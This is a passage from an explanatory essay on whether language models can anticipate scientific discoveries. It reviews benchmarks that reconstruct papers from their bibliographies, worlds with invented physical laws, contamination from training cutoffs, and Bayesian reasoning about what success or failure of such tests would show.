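where u is the relative speed and K is a constant that only experiments can determine. K is zero in Newton's physics and 1/c² in Einstein's. The tester could simulate experiments in a world where K is negative, so that moving clocks run fast. A model that recited relativity would get the sign wrong, while one that reasoned from the simulated results could get it right.

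## Can models anticipate papers published after their own cutoff?

A post-cutoff holdout, the last of the four ways to withhold the answer, tests a modern model on papers published after its own cutoff. This gives hundreds of test cases, while the history of physics has only a few discoveries on the scale of relativity.

The drawback is that most new papers are modest advances, and nobody knows yet which of them will matter. Citations take years to build up, and by then newer models have trained on the papers.

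### Recovering an idea from its bibliography

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could use the earlier works a paper cites to work out what the paper proposed. They started with 879 titles, 168 from the papers chosen for talks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 and 711 from *Nature Astronomy*, *Nature Chemistry*, *Nature Materials*, *Nature Medicine* and *Nature Physics*. They dropped papers that they could not identify or date, papers with fewer than three usable references, and others to save money or because a model had not produced enough ideas. This left 643 papers.

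For each paper, the researchers kept only the references dated before its publication. The models saw the titles and abstracts of these references under labels such as "ref-001". They saw nothing from the paper itself and could not search the web. Each model wrote five different hypotheses about what the paper proposed and cited references to support them.

Other models then judged each hypothesis against the real title and abstract. A hypothesis matched only if it described the same core idea, not just the same topic. The table shows the share of hypotheses that matched, averaged over the judges.

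| Model | Machine learning (%) | Physics (%) | Average of six fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 7.6 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.4 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

These rates look low partly because each model had to offer five different hypotheses, and usually at most one or two could be right. When Chen and colleagues looked only at the best model in each field, 14.6% of its hypotheses matched, but 55.1% of papers had at least one match.

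A model can match a paper without predicting its findings. One target, "How much do language models memorize?", estimates that a certain kind of model can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Kimi K3 proposed training models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and measuring how many bits they store. The judges unanimously accepted this as a match because it is the paper's central method. Kimi had guessed what researchers would measure and how, but it had not predicted the figure of 3.6. To pass an Einstein test, a system would also have to work out the result.

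Kimi may have seen the paper in training, because it had been online since May 2025, about ten months before Kimi's estimated cutoff. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff among the seven models. Of the best single model's hypotheses, 12.4% still matched, compared with 15.9% for the earlier papers.

The bibliography is a strong hint. Authors choose their references once they know what their paper argues, so the list shows which lines of research they combined. Somebody working on an open problem has no such list. The method would also not work on Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, which cites no other papers.

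### Choosing five ideas from twenty

Chen and colleagues also had the four best models work together. Each model wrote five hypotheses, criticised the other models' hypotheses, and could then revise its own. The researchers then sorted the 20 hypotheses into five groups of four. Within each group, models compared pairs and voted for the hypothesis that better fitted the bibliography, without seeing the real paper. The five winners matched 36.0% of the time on average across the six fields.

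The table compares this procedure with other ways of choosing five hypotheses, this time counting every paper equally. The last two rows use hypotheses from before the revisions.

| How the five hypotheses were chosen | Matched (%) |
|---|---|
| At random, one from each group | 12.3 |
| All from the best single model in the field | 14.6 |
| By the models' criticism, revision and voting | 35.6 |
| The best in each group, picked by looking at the judges' verdicts | 30.8 |
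| The best five of all 20, picked the same way | 44.5 |

The procedure beat the fourth row, so revision must have helped as well as selection, unless the judging was more generous. The final hypotheses were about twice as long as the originals, which gave judges more material to accept. The panels of judges also differed slightly, and Claude and GPT were more lenient than Kimi and GLM. Chen and colleagues have not yet reported how often human experts agree with the model judges, or how often the judges accept deliberately wrong answers.

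When the models worked together, at least one hypothesis matched the paper's idea for 57.1% of papers, barely more than the 55.1% for the best single models. But on those papers, roughly three in five of the group's hypotheses matched, compared with about one in four for a single model. The group was better at recognising and refining a good idea that one of its members could already produce, which is useful because a researcher can follow up only a few suggestions.

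### Supplying the inspirations

Two earlier tests gave the models more help. In *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), chemists divided each of 51 papers from 2024 into a research question, a summary of existing methods, the main hypothesis, and usually one to three "inspirations". An inspiration is an earlier piece of knowledge that the paper's authors combined with existing methods to reach their hypothesis. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, had to reproduce the hypothesis.

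In one example from the paper, the model only has to combine the inspirations it is given to reach the hypothesis. The question is how to obtain deuterium gas, a heavy form of hydrogen, more efficiently, and the best existing methods use electricity. The three inspirations are a ruthenium catalyst, a nitrogen-doped electrode, and heavy water. The hypothesis is that a nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode will work well in heavy water.

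An equivalent test for special relativity would give the model the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and Poincaré's procedure for setting clocks by light signals. This would spare the model from searching thousands of pages to find out that clocks matter, but it would still have to realise that there is no true time other than the time these clocks show.

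When Yang and colleagues gave the system the right inspirations, experts judged that its best hypothesis covered all the key points for 21 of the 51 target papers. It did so for only two when the system had to choose inspirations from 300 papers. The two setups differed in other ways, so the choice of inspirations may not explain the whole drop. The second setup was still easier than real research, because about 120 of the 300 papers were inspirations for at least one target paper.

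Both results depend on a selection step that used the known answer. The system generated many hypotheses for each question, and GPT-4o compared them with the real one to decide which to show the experts. The system could produce the right hypothesis, but its own ranking was almost no help in picking it out. In a run with 300 candidate papers, the hypotheses that GPT-4o rated as full matches were on average 49% of the way down the system's list, compared with 50% for a random ordering.

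*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 1,386 papers from 12 fields, using a language model to divide them up. Five doctoral students checked 62 of the papers and found no major error in 91.9%. The benchmark tests finding inspirations and using them separately.

To test whether models could find the papers that inspired a target paper, the researchers mixed the two or three true inspirations with 25 papers closely related to the target, 25 from the same field and 25 from other fields. GPT-4o, allowed to choose three, found 45.7% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% expected from random choice. A model that discarded the 50 less related papers and guessed among the rest would find about 11%, so GPT-4o was doing more than sorting by subject. However, real researchers don't have a shortlist that is guaranteed to contain the answer.

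To test whether models could use inspirations once they had them, the researchers supplied the true ones and asked for the hypothesis. The best model, Qwen Plus, had an average score of 2.9 out of five, where a three meant that it had found two key points but not all of them. So models often missed part of the answer even when they were given the right inspirations. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

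### Scoring free proposals

Researchers can also let a model propose its own ideas and check whether anyone later published something similar. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 write 200 research ideas on ten topics in AI. The model could consult papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the name of the topic for the rest. Software then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

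Each of these papers had an importance score,

0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its number of citations, scaled so that the most-cited paper counts as 1 and the least-cited as 0, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the score of the most important paper it matched, or zero if it matched none.

81% of the ideas written with access to earlier papers matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of ideas written without it. A model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. Among the ideas written with access to papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower against later research. Jiang concludes that model judges overrate ideas that merely sound new. But a truly new idea is less likely to resemble what others publish, so the same pattern could appear even if the judge were right.

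The matches were often to minor work. The median score for the first group was 0.403, about what a conference paper with 0.5% of the most-cited paper's citations would earn. The 81% figure also depends on Jiang's threshold for a match, which was a similarity of 0.96. The software gave nearly all AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, and at a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched something.

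A more serious problem is that Llama 3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the date when the "future" begins. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but the model may have trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang's example of a clear success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method released in August 2023 for guiding image generators with a picture. Removing papers from before 2024 would show how much this overlap affects the results.

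Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity. An idea that nobody else pursues within 30 months scores zero, whether it is worthless or ahead of its time. The scoring therefore suits ordinary research better than the kind of discovery Hassabis and Wolf have in mind.

### Does performance fall after the cutoff?

If a model does worse on papers from after its cutoff, some of its success on earlier papers may have come from memory. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) made this comparison with 30 neuroscience papers, turning each into a branching investigation in which the model proposed what to study, designed an experiment, received the result, and eventually stated its conclusions. The model received hints when its proposals did not fit the paper. GPT-5, the best of the five models, explored only about 35% of the subtopics.

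Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. Cui takes this as evidence that models rely heavily on familiar knowledge, but gives no figures for the size of the drop. With 30 papers split into two groups, a few difficult ones could also make a large difference.

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIdeaBench*, found no sign that memory helped. They asked models for new hypotheses in 40 research areas and had model judges score them out of ten for originality, feasibility and other qualities. They had chosen source papers for each area, nearly all from after the models' cutoffs, and they made two further checks:

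- They looked at whether a model scored higher when its cutoff was later relative to the source paper. The score changed by only 0.007 points per year when models worked from a fixed reading list, and by −0.012 when they searched for papers themselves. Neither differed significantly from zero.
- They asked 21 models to recite the background and reference list of each paper. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average overlap was 0.014 for the background and 0.060 for the references. Models that could reproduce more tended to score slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.32.

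In the second check, most models also responded that they were unfamiliar with the papers. This adds little evidence, because the tests with economic facts showed that a model can use information even when it responds that it doesn't have it.

The two benchmarks disagree largely because they reward different things. In InquiTree, a model scores well by reaching a particular paper's conclusions, so remembering the paper helps. AgentIdeaBench does not require a model to reproduce any paper, and doing so could lower its score because the judges search for earlier work before they rate originality. Mo and colleagues show that memory did not inflate their scores, but they do not show that models can recover unfamiliar findings as easily as familiar ones.

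On ResearchBench, GPT-4o found 45.7% of the inspirations in the full set of papers and 45.2% in those published after July 2024. These similar scores don't show that memory matters little, because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before any of the papers came out.

Reconstruction allows a better comparison because it tested models with different cutoffs on the same papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a cutoff of January 2025, when only 33 of the 643 papers were public. Its match rate still fell from 9.8% on papers public by 22 March 2026 to 7.8% on later ones. Memory can explain little of that drop, so the later papers were probably harder to guess. Kimi K3 could have trained on all 407 of the earlier papers, yet its match rate fell by almost the same amount, from 10.9% to 8.8%. If the cutoffs are right, memory contributed little to either model's results. The drop in InquiTree might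 also come partly from harder papers, which Cui could check by comparing models with different cutoffs on each paper.

### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system announced in February 2025 in which several copies of the company's Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his group had already answered in unpublished laboratory work.

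The question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria in virus-like particles. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, usually infect only a narrow range of hosts, but nearly identical cf-PICIs appear in many species. Penadés's group had found that a cf-PICI makes its own protein shell and attaches tails taken from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so using tails from different phages lets the DNA enter many species. After two days, the system ranked this explanation first.

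The system could not have copied the finding from a paper, but *New Scientist* reported that the system had received the group's 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take phage tails. At that time the researchers thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that all the pieces had already been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

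His reply is reasonable, since combining known facts is a large part of science, and his own group had not made this connection immediately. However, the researchers supplied both the question and the most important inspiration, much as in MOOSE-Chem. The system may also have reached the answer by overlooking the supposed restriction to a single cell, rather than by finding a reason to doubt it. One success is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so testers would need many unpublished results, including some where the obvious combination of earlier findings is wrong.

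### Remaining leaks

A paper's idea can become public before the paper's publication date. Physicists often post preprints, free early versions of their papers, long before a journal publishes them. In the Reconstruction set, 68 of the 138 physics papers were public before 2026, compared with one of the 78 medical papers. Chen and colleagues searched for the earliest public version of each paper, but ideas also appear in conference talks, theses and grant summaries, which the search could easily miss.

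Preprints can also contaminate a bibliography. Authors often add references when they revise a paper for a journal, and some of these may be responses to the preprint. If testers filter the references by the paper's journal publication date, they could leave in an abstract that describes the target idea.

The models' cutoffs are uncertain too. Companies had not published cutoffs for four of the seven models in Reconstruction, so Chen and colleagues estimated them by subtracting 116 days from each model's release date. That was the shortest gap among the three models with known cutoffs, but the other four could have had shorter gaps and therefore later cutoffs than estimated. Cui warns that developers may add newer material in later training without saying so. A company can also change the model behind an existing name, so a test repeated a few months later may use a different model.

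Web search is the most direct leak, because a model may find the target paper. Testers can limit a search by date, but web pages change and search engines sometimes record the wrong date. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same fixed set of references. Removing search may not make a model's ideas much less original. When Mo and colleagues let models search the literature, the feasibility scores of the models' hypotheses rose by 1.21 points out of ten, but their originality did not change significantly.

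Researchers could close most of these gaps by asking models for ideas now, saving the answers, and comparing them with papers that appear over the next few years. This would rule out the possibility that a model had trained on the finished paper. Models could still draw on hints from the same researchers' earlier work, as in Penadés's case, but human scientists have those hints too.

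## Are there reasons to think that language models cannot pass?

GPT-1900 is a small model, so its failures do not tell us whether a stronger one could find relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, published in January 2026, Zahavy argues that a larger language model would fail too, because it would lack a kind of reasoning that Einstein used. His argument has five steps:

1. A new theory starts from new axioms, which neither logic nor pattern-finding can supply.
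2. Observations did not force general relativity on Einstein.
3. Einstein reached its first principle by imagining a physical experience.
4. Language models work only with text, so they cannot do the same.
5. An AI that could invent such a theory would need a simulated world to act in.

The argument identifies a hard part of discovery, but it does not show that language models are incapable of it.

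### Three kinds of inference

The first step uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. The orbits of the planets provide an example of each kind of inference:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | The result | Newton's law and Neptune's position give the pull on Uranus |
| Induction | Many cases and their results | A rule | The planets' distances and periods give Kepler's third law |
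| Abduction | A surprising result | A cause or a new rule that would explain it | The odd motion of Uranus suggests an unseen planet |

Zahavy thinks language models are already good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, by checking which of their assumptions conflicted. But he argues that it could not come up with the assumptions itself.

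Abduction covers both Le Verrier's proposal of an unseen planet, which kept Newton's law, and Einstein's theory, which replaced it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes language models can do the easier kind, choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. He argues that they can't do "manipulative abduction", which the article describes as inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. In Zahavy's paper, the term means thinking by doing, with real or imagined objects. His argument works only if the two descriptions are equivalent, so that a truly new idea can come only from real or imagined physical action.

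### Did the data call for a new theory?

Zahavy supports the second step by pointing out that Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Experiments had also confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass (its resistance to being pushed) equals its gravitational mass (which determines its weight). Mercury's orbit was a known anomaly, but astronomers could attribute it to Vulcan, a hypothetical planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct.

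How small the Mercury error looks depends on the comparison. In a century Mercury travels about

415 × 360 × 3,600 ≈ 538 million arcseconds

around the Sun, and the unexplained shift is 43 arcseconds, or one part in 12.5 million. A program that minimised its average error would barely register it. But astronomers had measured the shift as 45 ± 5 arcseconds, so it was nine times the uncertainty. A program that compared each error with the precision of the measurement would rank Mercury as a serious failure.

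Language models also learn from text, not from planetary positions, and by 1911 physicists were writing about a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, and special relativity, which does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy considers it plausible that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as software finds faulty code. He is right that finding a contradiction is easier than resolving it, but a model could have used this one as a clue without any error in the astronomical data.

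### The lift

The third step is about the lift thought experiment. Zahavy argues that Einstein compared the imagined sensation of acceleration with the remembered sensation of weight, found them identical, and concluded that they were the same thing. He cites Einstein's remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.

Part of this reasoning also works as algebra. If x is the distance an object has fallen, Newton's theory gives

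mᵢ d²x/dt² = m_g g,

where mᵢ is the inertial mass, m_g is the gravitational mass and g is the strength of gravity. The two masses are equal, so they cancel, and every object accelerates at g. Now measure positions from a lift that is falling freely, using x′ = x − ½gt². The acceleration becomes

d²x′/dt² = g − g = 0,

so gravity has disappeared for everything in the lift. A language model can do this calculation without having felt anything. Einstein went further when he proposed that no experiment of any kind, including one with light, could reveal the difference between gravity and acceleration. The algebra does not justify that extension, and neither does the sensation of falling.

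Einstein's account of his thinking describes one way of finding the equivalence principle, but there may be others. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies. In one, Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by treating gravity as the exchange of particles. That route is mostly deduction, but it relies on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911, and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for. In the other, Michael Farmer describes "identity abduction", in which someone recognises that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity. A diagram or an equation can prompt that recognition, just as a sensation can.

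A test with a 1906 cutoff would address Zahavy's claim more directly than the 1911 version. He locates the jump in the equivalence principle, which was already in print by 1911, and curved spacetime is one of the assumptions he would give a model before asking it to derive general relativity.

### World models as a remedy

The fourth step is partly out of date, because many current models also train on images and video. Zahavy anticipates this objection. He argues that a video generator such as Google's Veo has no model of gravity and shows an apple falling because unsupported apples usually fall in its training videos. He places more hope in world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which let a user intervene in a generated scene and see what follows. A future version might let an AI cut the cable of a simulated lift. He reports no experiment with such a system and limits the proposal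 to the physical sciences.

A simulator would help with only half of Einstein's thought experiment. It could show light curving inside a lift that accelerates through empty space, but it could not establish whether light also curves in a lift standing on Earth, because a simulator programmed with the physics of 1911 would only reproduce what its programmers had assumed. A world model trained on video would not settle the question either. The effect in a real lift is far too small for a camera to record, so the AI would still have to decide that the two cases are the same.

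### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda give their own counterexample to the claim about physical experience. When Planck introduced units of energy in 1900, he was counting the ways to divide a fixed amount of energy among many oscillators, a method he took from Ludwig Boltzmann. He did not need to imagine falling or being pushed. This is a strong objection because Planck's discovery changed physics about as much as Einstein's did.

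Their explanation of what models lack is less convincing. They argue that Planck abandoned the older physics because its prediction of infinite energy was intolerable, and that a system can invent a new axiom only if being wrong has a physical cost. They write the condition as

∂E/∂ε > 0,

where E is the energy an operation uses and ε is the size of the error in its output. A computer chip uses no more energy to produce a wrong token than a right one, so current language models fail the condition.

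Planck's story does not fit this argument well. As Balani and Panda mention, he already had a formula that matched the measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. The infinite energy became a famous problem only later, and Paul Ehrenfest named it the "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911. Balani and Panda also describe the years Planck lost to failed attempts and the professional hostility Boltzmann faced for defending atoms, but neither is energy used per operation. Training by rewards can penalize a model's errors without using extra electricity for each one.

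Balani and Panda also offer a proof, which concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p.

With fixed parameters and settings, a model's entropy, H, depends only on the text the model has received. That does not support the conclusion that H cannot reflect whether a problem goes beyond the training data, because the text includes the problem. H could be higher for unfamiliar problems, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

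Balani and Panda cite one experiment, by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, and ran none of their own. He gave three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, questions that ranged from recalling known results to reasoning about situations unlike any in their training data. The largest model answered all of the recall questions correctly but only 17% of the unfamiliar ones, while its average entropy differed by only 0.011 nats between the two (nats are the unit of entropy when calculated with natural logarithms). So the model's entropy gave almost no warning that it was likely to be wrong. This finding is useful for judging reliability, but Gamal Eldin did not ask any model to propose a theory. Balani and Panda suggest testing whether hardware that uses more energy when it makes larger errors would produce better hypotheses, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

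### Discovery as compression

Zahavy argues against the view, which he attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that scientific discovery is a form of data compression. For example, Kepler's third law replaces a list of orbital periods with one short rule. Language models already compress text, because a token that a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter files. If discovery is compression, a model might need only more data and computing power to make discoveries.

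One version of this view compares theories by their total description length,

L(theory) + L(data, given the theory),

where L is a length in bits. A more complicated theory has to pay for itself by describing the data more briefly. If errors follow a bell curve, a measurement that lies z standard errors from the prediction costs an extra z²/(2 ln 2) bits. For Mercury z is about 9, so explaining the anomaly would save roughly 58 bits. That might pay for one adjusted number, such as the small change to the inverse-square law that Hall suggested, but probably not for a theory of curved spacetime. This supports Zahavy, who expects a system driven by compression to patch Newton's theory.

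The calculation changes if the system has more to explain than Mercury's orbit. General relativity also explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and it removes the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity. The mathematics of curved spaces was already in print, so a theory could refer to it without adding much length. Zahavy replies that the theory looked simple only once it was finished, and that Einstein had to work through more complicated and incorrect versions first. That is a good argument against a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but not against using compression to judge the finished theory.

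Shalyt and colleagues use compression in roughly this way, and treat a discovery as progress if it brings more phenomena under a simpler mathematical structure. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, and know of no AI discovery in the last group. They worry about the effects of training rather than a lack of creativity. In their view, training pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first and may need years of work before there is evidence for it.

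A vintage model compresses what physicists wrote, not what they observed. Researchers have also trained a model directly on observations, using simulated planetary orbits.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues published the orbital experiment that 张 described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* in July 2025, not July 2026 as 张 states. They simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation, and its error remained small even 100 steps ahead.

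To find out whether the model had learned anything like gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, for the same reason that all objects fall alike. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test system in this extra training. After that, only the distance changes within a system, so a model that had learned the inverse-square rule could work out the remaining forces.

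The predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described them. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

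张 describes the model as producing a different law for each planetary system, but each sample combined points from many systems. Vafa and colleagues drew all five samples from the same test set, so some of the variation between the laws may come from the search program, which can settle on a different formula each time if no simple one fits. The safer conclusion is that the model predicted orbits very well without learning a law of gravity that it could apply to a new task.

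A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the model's design was partly responsible. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training it had no information that tokens 3,000 and 3,001 were adjacent, and it never fully learned how the tokens were arranged in space. Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use.

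With 100 positions, the model's internal activity closely matched the size and shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. With only two, it matched the gravitational force, with a correlation measure (R²) of about 0.999. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. Over a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that has only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration.

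This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the researchers supplied part of Newton's theory by choosing how much of the past the model could use. They also had to know what to look for inside the model, which never produced a written law. The model with 100 positions made better predictions, so a developer who wanted the most accurate model would have discarded the one that represented the force.

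Neither experiment provides much evidence about models trained on physics texts. The orbital models were not trained on text, whereas a vintage model with a 1911 cutoff would have Newton's law in its training data and could use it without rediscovering it. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times, along with ten values of an unnamed quantity (the gravitational force), and had to predict the other values. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. They evidently failed to recognise that it applied. Recognising which known idea fits an unlabelled problem is part of discovery, but it is different from inventing the idea.

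### Worlds with invented laws

Shalyt and colleagues propose testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, alongside the 1911 test. Because the designers invent the laws, a model can't have learned them from a history book or a mislabelled journal, so testers can use the strongest modern models. Several groups have built such worlds.

NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a real law (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). The model chooses experiments and has to recover the hidden equation. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks and that slight measurement noise roughly halved their performance. They consider these tasks too close to known physics because the relevant variables are mostly given.

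Their own benchmark has 22 worlds with stranger features, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions, or forces that change over time. A model places particles, watches them move, and then submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. To pass, its prediction error must be below 10% of the normal variation, and its explanation must earn at least 90% of the marks from a model judge using an expert's marking scheme. The best of 11 models passed in about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an invisible particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, much as in the orbital experiments.

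Wiemann and colleagues told the models to look for a law and warned them that the physics might be unfamiliar. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without either hint, in simulated rooms with balls and boxes. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. The models could push and throw objects and build instruments, but had no assigned task. A discovery counted only if the final report stated the law correctly and the model's own experiments supported everything in the report.

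OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs with altered physics (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. In one scene, a force pushed a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly switched the force off. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start to move without being touched, put off the experiment it had planned, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

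GPT-6 Astra's success is a small example of what Peirce meant by abduction. A surprising observation led the model to a new rule, which it then tested. This result does not refute Zahavy's argument, because the model could act in a simulated world, much as he recommends. But it received its observations as structured data and had no body, so a language model can apparently make some use of such a world without the physical sensations he thinks Einstein relied on.

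Claude Opus 5 scored zero because none of its reports met the standard of evidence, but it identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, as often as GPT-6 Astra made discoveries. The judge was another OpenAI model, so it would be worth repeating the grading with a judge from a different company. GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it to look for a law and gave it a clue. The rate fell from 16.7% to 4.8% when they took away its ability to build instruments. Each difference is only five runs out of 42 and could be due to chance. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

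The room with ordinary physics served as a decoy, like the orbit of Uranus in a test of relativity. Across all models, 36.1% of reports on this room either claimed an altered law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour. DeepSeek Flash, for example, inferred that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this room contained either error.

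In an artificial world, a model can't already know the answer, but it can still use modern ideas from its training data. A force that switches off after a push is unusual, but familiar words can describe it. Even in a world where moving clocks run fast, a modern model would have an advantage that no physicist had in 1904, because its training data includes the idea that clocks can measure different times.

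## What would success or failure show?

GPT-1900 described light as made of "disconnected parts" and failed to explain the accelerating lift. The strength of either result as evidence depends on how probable it was under each possible explanation. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 10, and a ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

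The claim being tested is that the usual way of building language models, pretraining followed by post-training, can produce a system capable of a discovery like relativity.

### Rival explanations

A success can have other causes than an ability to discover, and a failure can have other causes than the lack of it. Testers can check for most of them:

| Result | Rival explanation | A way to check |
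|---|---|---|
| Success | Later text leaked in | Search the training data for the theory, and repeat the test with a stricter cutoff |
| Success | The question contained a hint | Ask a less specific question |
| Success | One of many answers was lucky | Count all the successes, and ask for a further consequence of the theory |
| Success | The idea was nearly in print already | Compare the answer with the closest earlier work |
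| Failure | The model is too small | Train a model of the same size on modern text and see whether it can follow the theory |
| Failure | The old text is poor | Check that the main papers are there, with readable equations |
| Failure | The model had no experiments | Supply results that physicists of the time could have obtained |
| Failure | The model had too few attempts | Run more |
| Failure | Post-training was weak | Give the model hard textbook problems of the period |

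If the idea was nearly in print by the cutoff, the model may have found the answer by itself, but the discovery was small. Poincaré's version of relativity would be an example with an early 1905 cutoff.

### The failure of a small model

Suppose that a model with 3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-1900, would fail 99% of the time even if the claim were true, and would always fail if it were false. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then

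0.99 / 1 = 0.99.

Someone who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%. The 99% is a guess, and a model this weak may be even more likely to fail.

A success would prove the claim in this example only because the example ignores leaks and luck. If leaks and luck produce a false success in 1% of tests, the probability of a success is about 2% when the claim is true and 1% when it is false. A success would then only double the odds that the claim is true, raising its probability from 50% to about 67%. We would therefore probably learn little from testing a very small model, whether it succeeds or fails.

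Failure becomes more informative as the model gets stronger. The table again starts from 50% and leaves out false successes.

| Chance that the model succeeds if the claim is true (%) | Probability of the claim after a failure (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7 |
| 30 | 41 |
| 80 | 17 |

### What would make a failure informative?

Nobody knows how large a model must be to discover relativity, but testers can check whether a particular model is too weak to be worth testing. They can give it Einstein's two postulates and ask it to derive special relativity from them. If it can't, it lacks the mathematics, and its failure to find the postulates on its own is no evidence about its creativity. If it can do the derivation but never finds the postulates, it has failed at the creative step, which is what the test is meant to measure.

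The supply of old text limits how strong the model can be. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion of the pre-1931 tokens that Levine and colleagues hope to collect would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Training it would take about 700 times as much computing as training GPT-1900, but only about 1/37 as much as training Inkling, the modern open model. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text.

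For a failure to be informative, the model might need to be at least about that size, trained on German and French journals as well as English ones, with readable equations, and given long practice at solving the physics problems of its period. These requirements are rough guesses, and a model that met them could still fail the exercise with the postulates.

If a capable model finds the theory in 1% of its attempts, the probability that it misses it every time is 37% over 100 attempts (0.99^100) and about 5% over 300. Several hundred attempts without a success would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model's success rate is below 1%, provided that the judge can recognise a correct answer and doesn't accept phrases that match only by luck.

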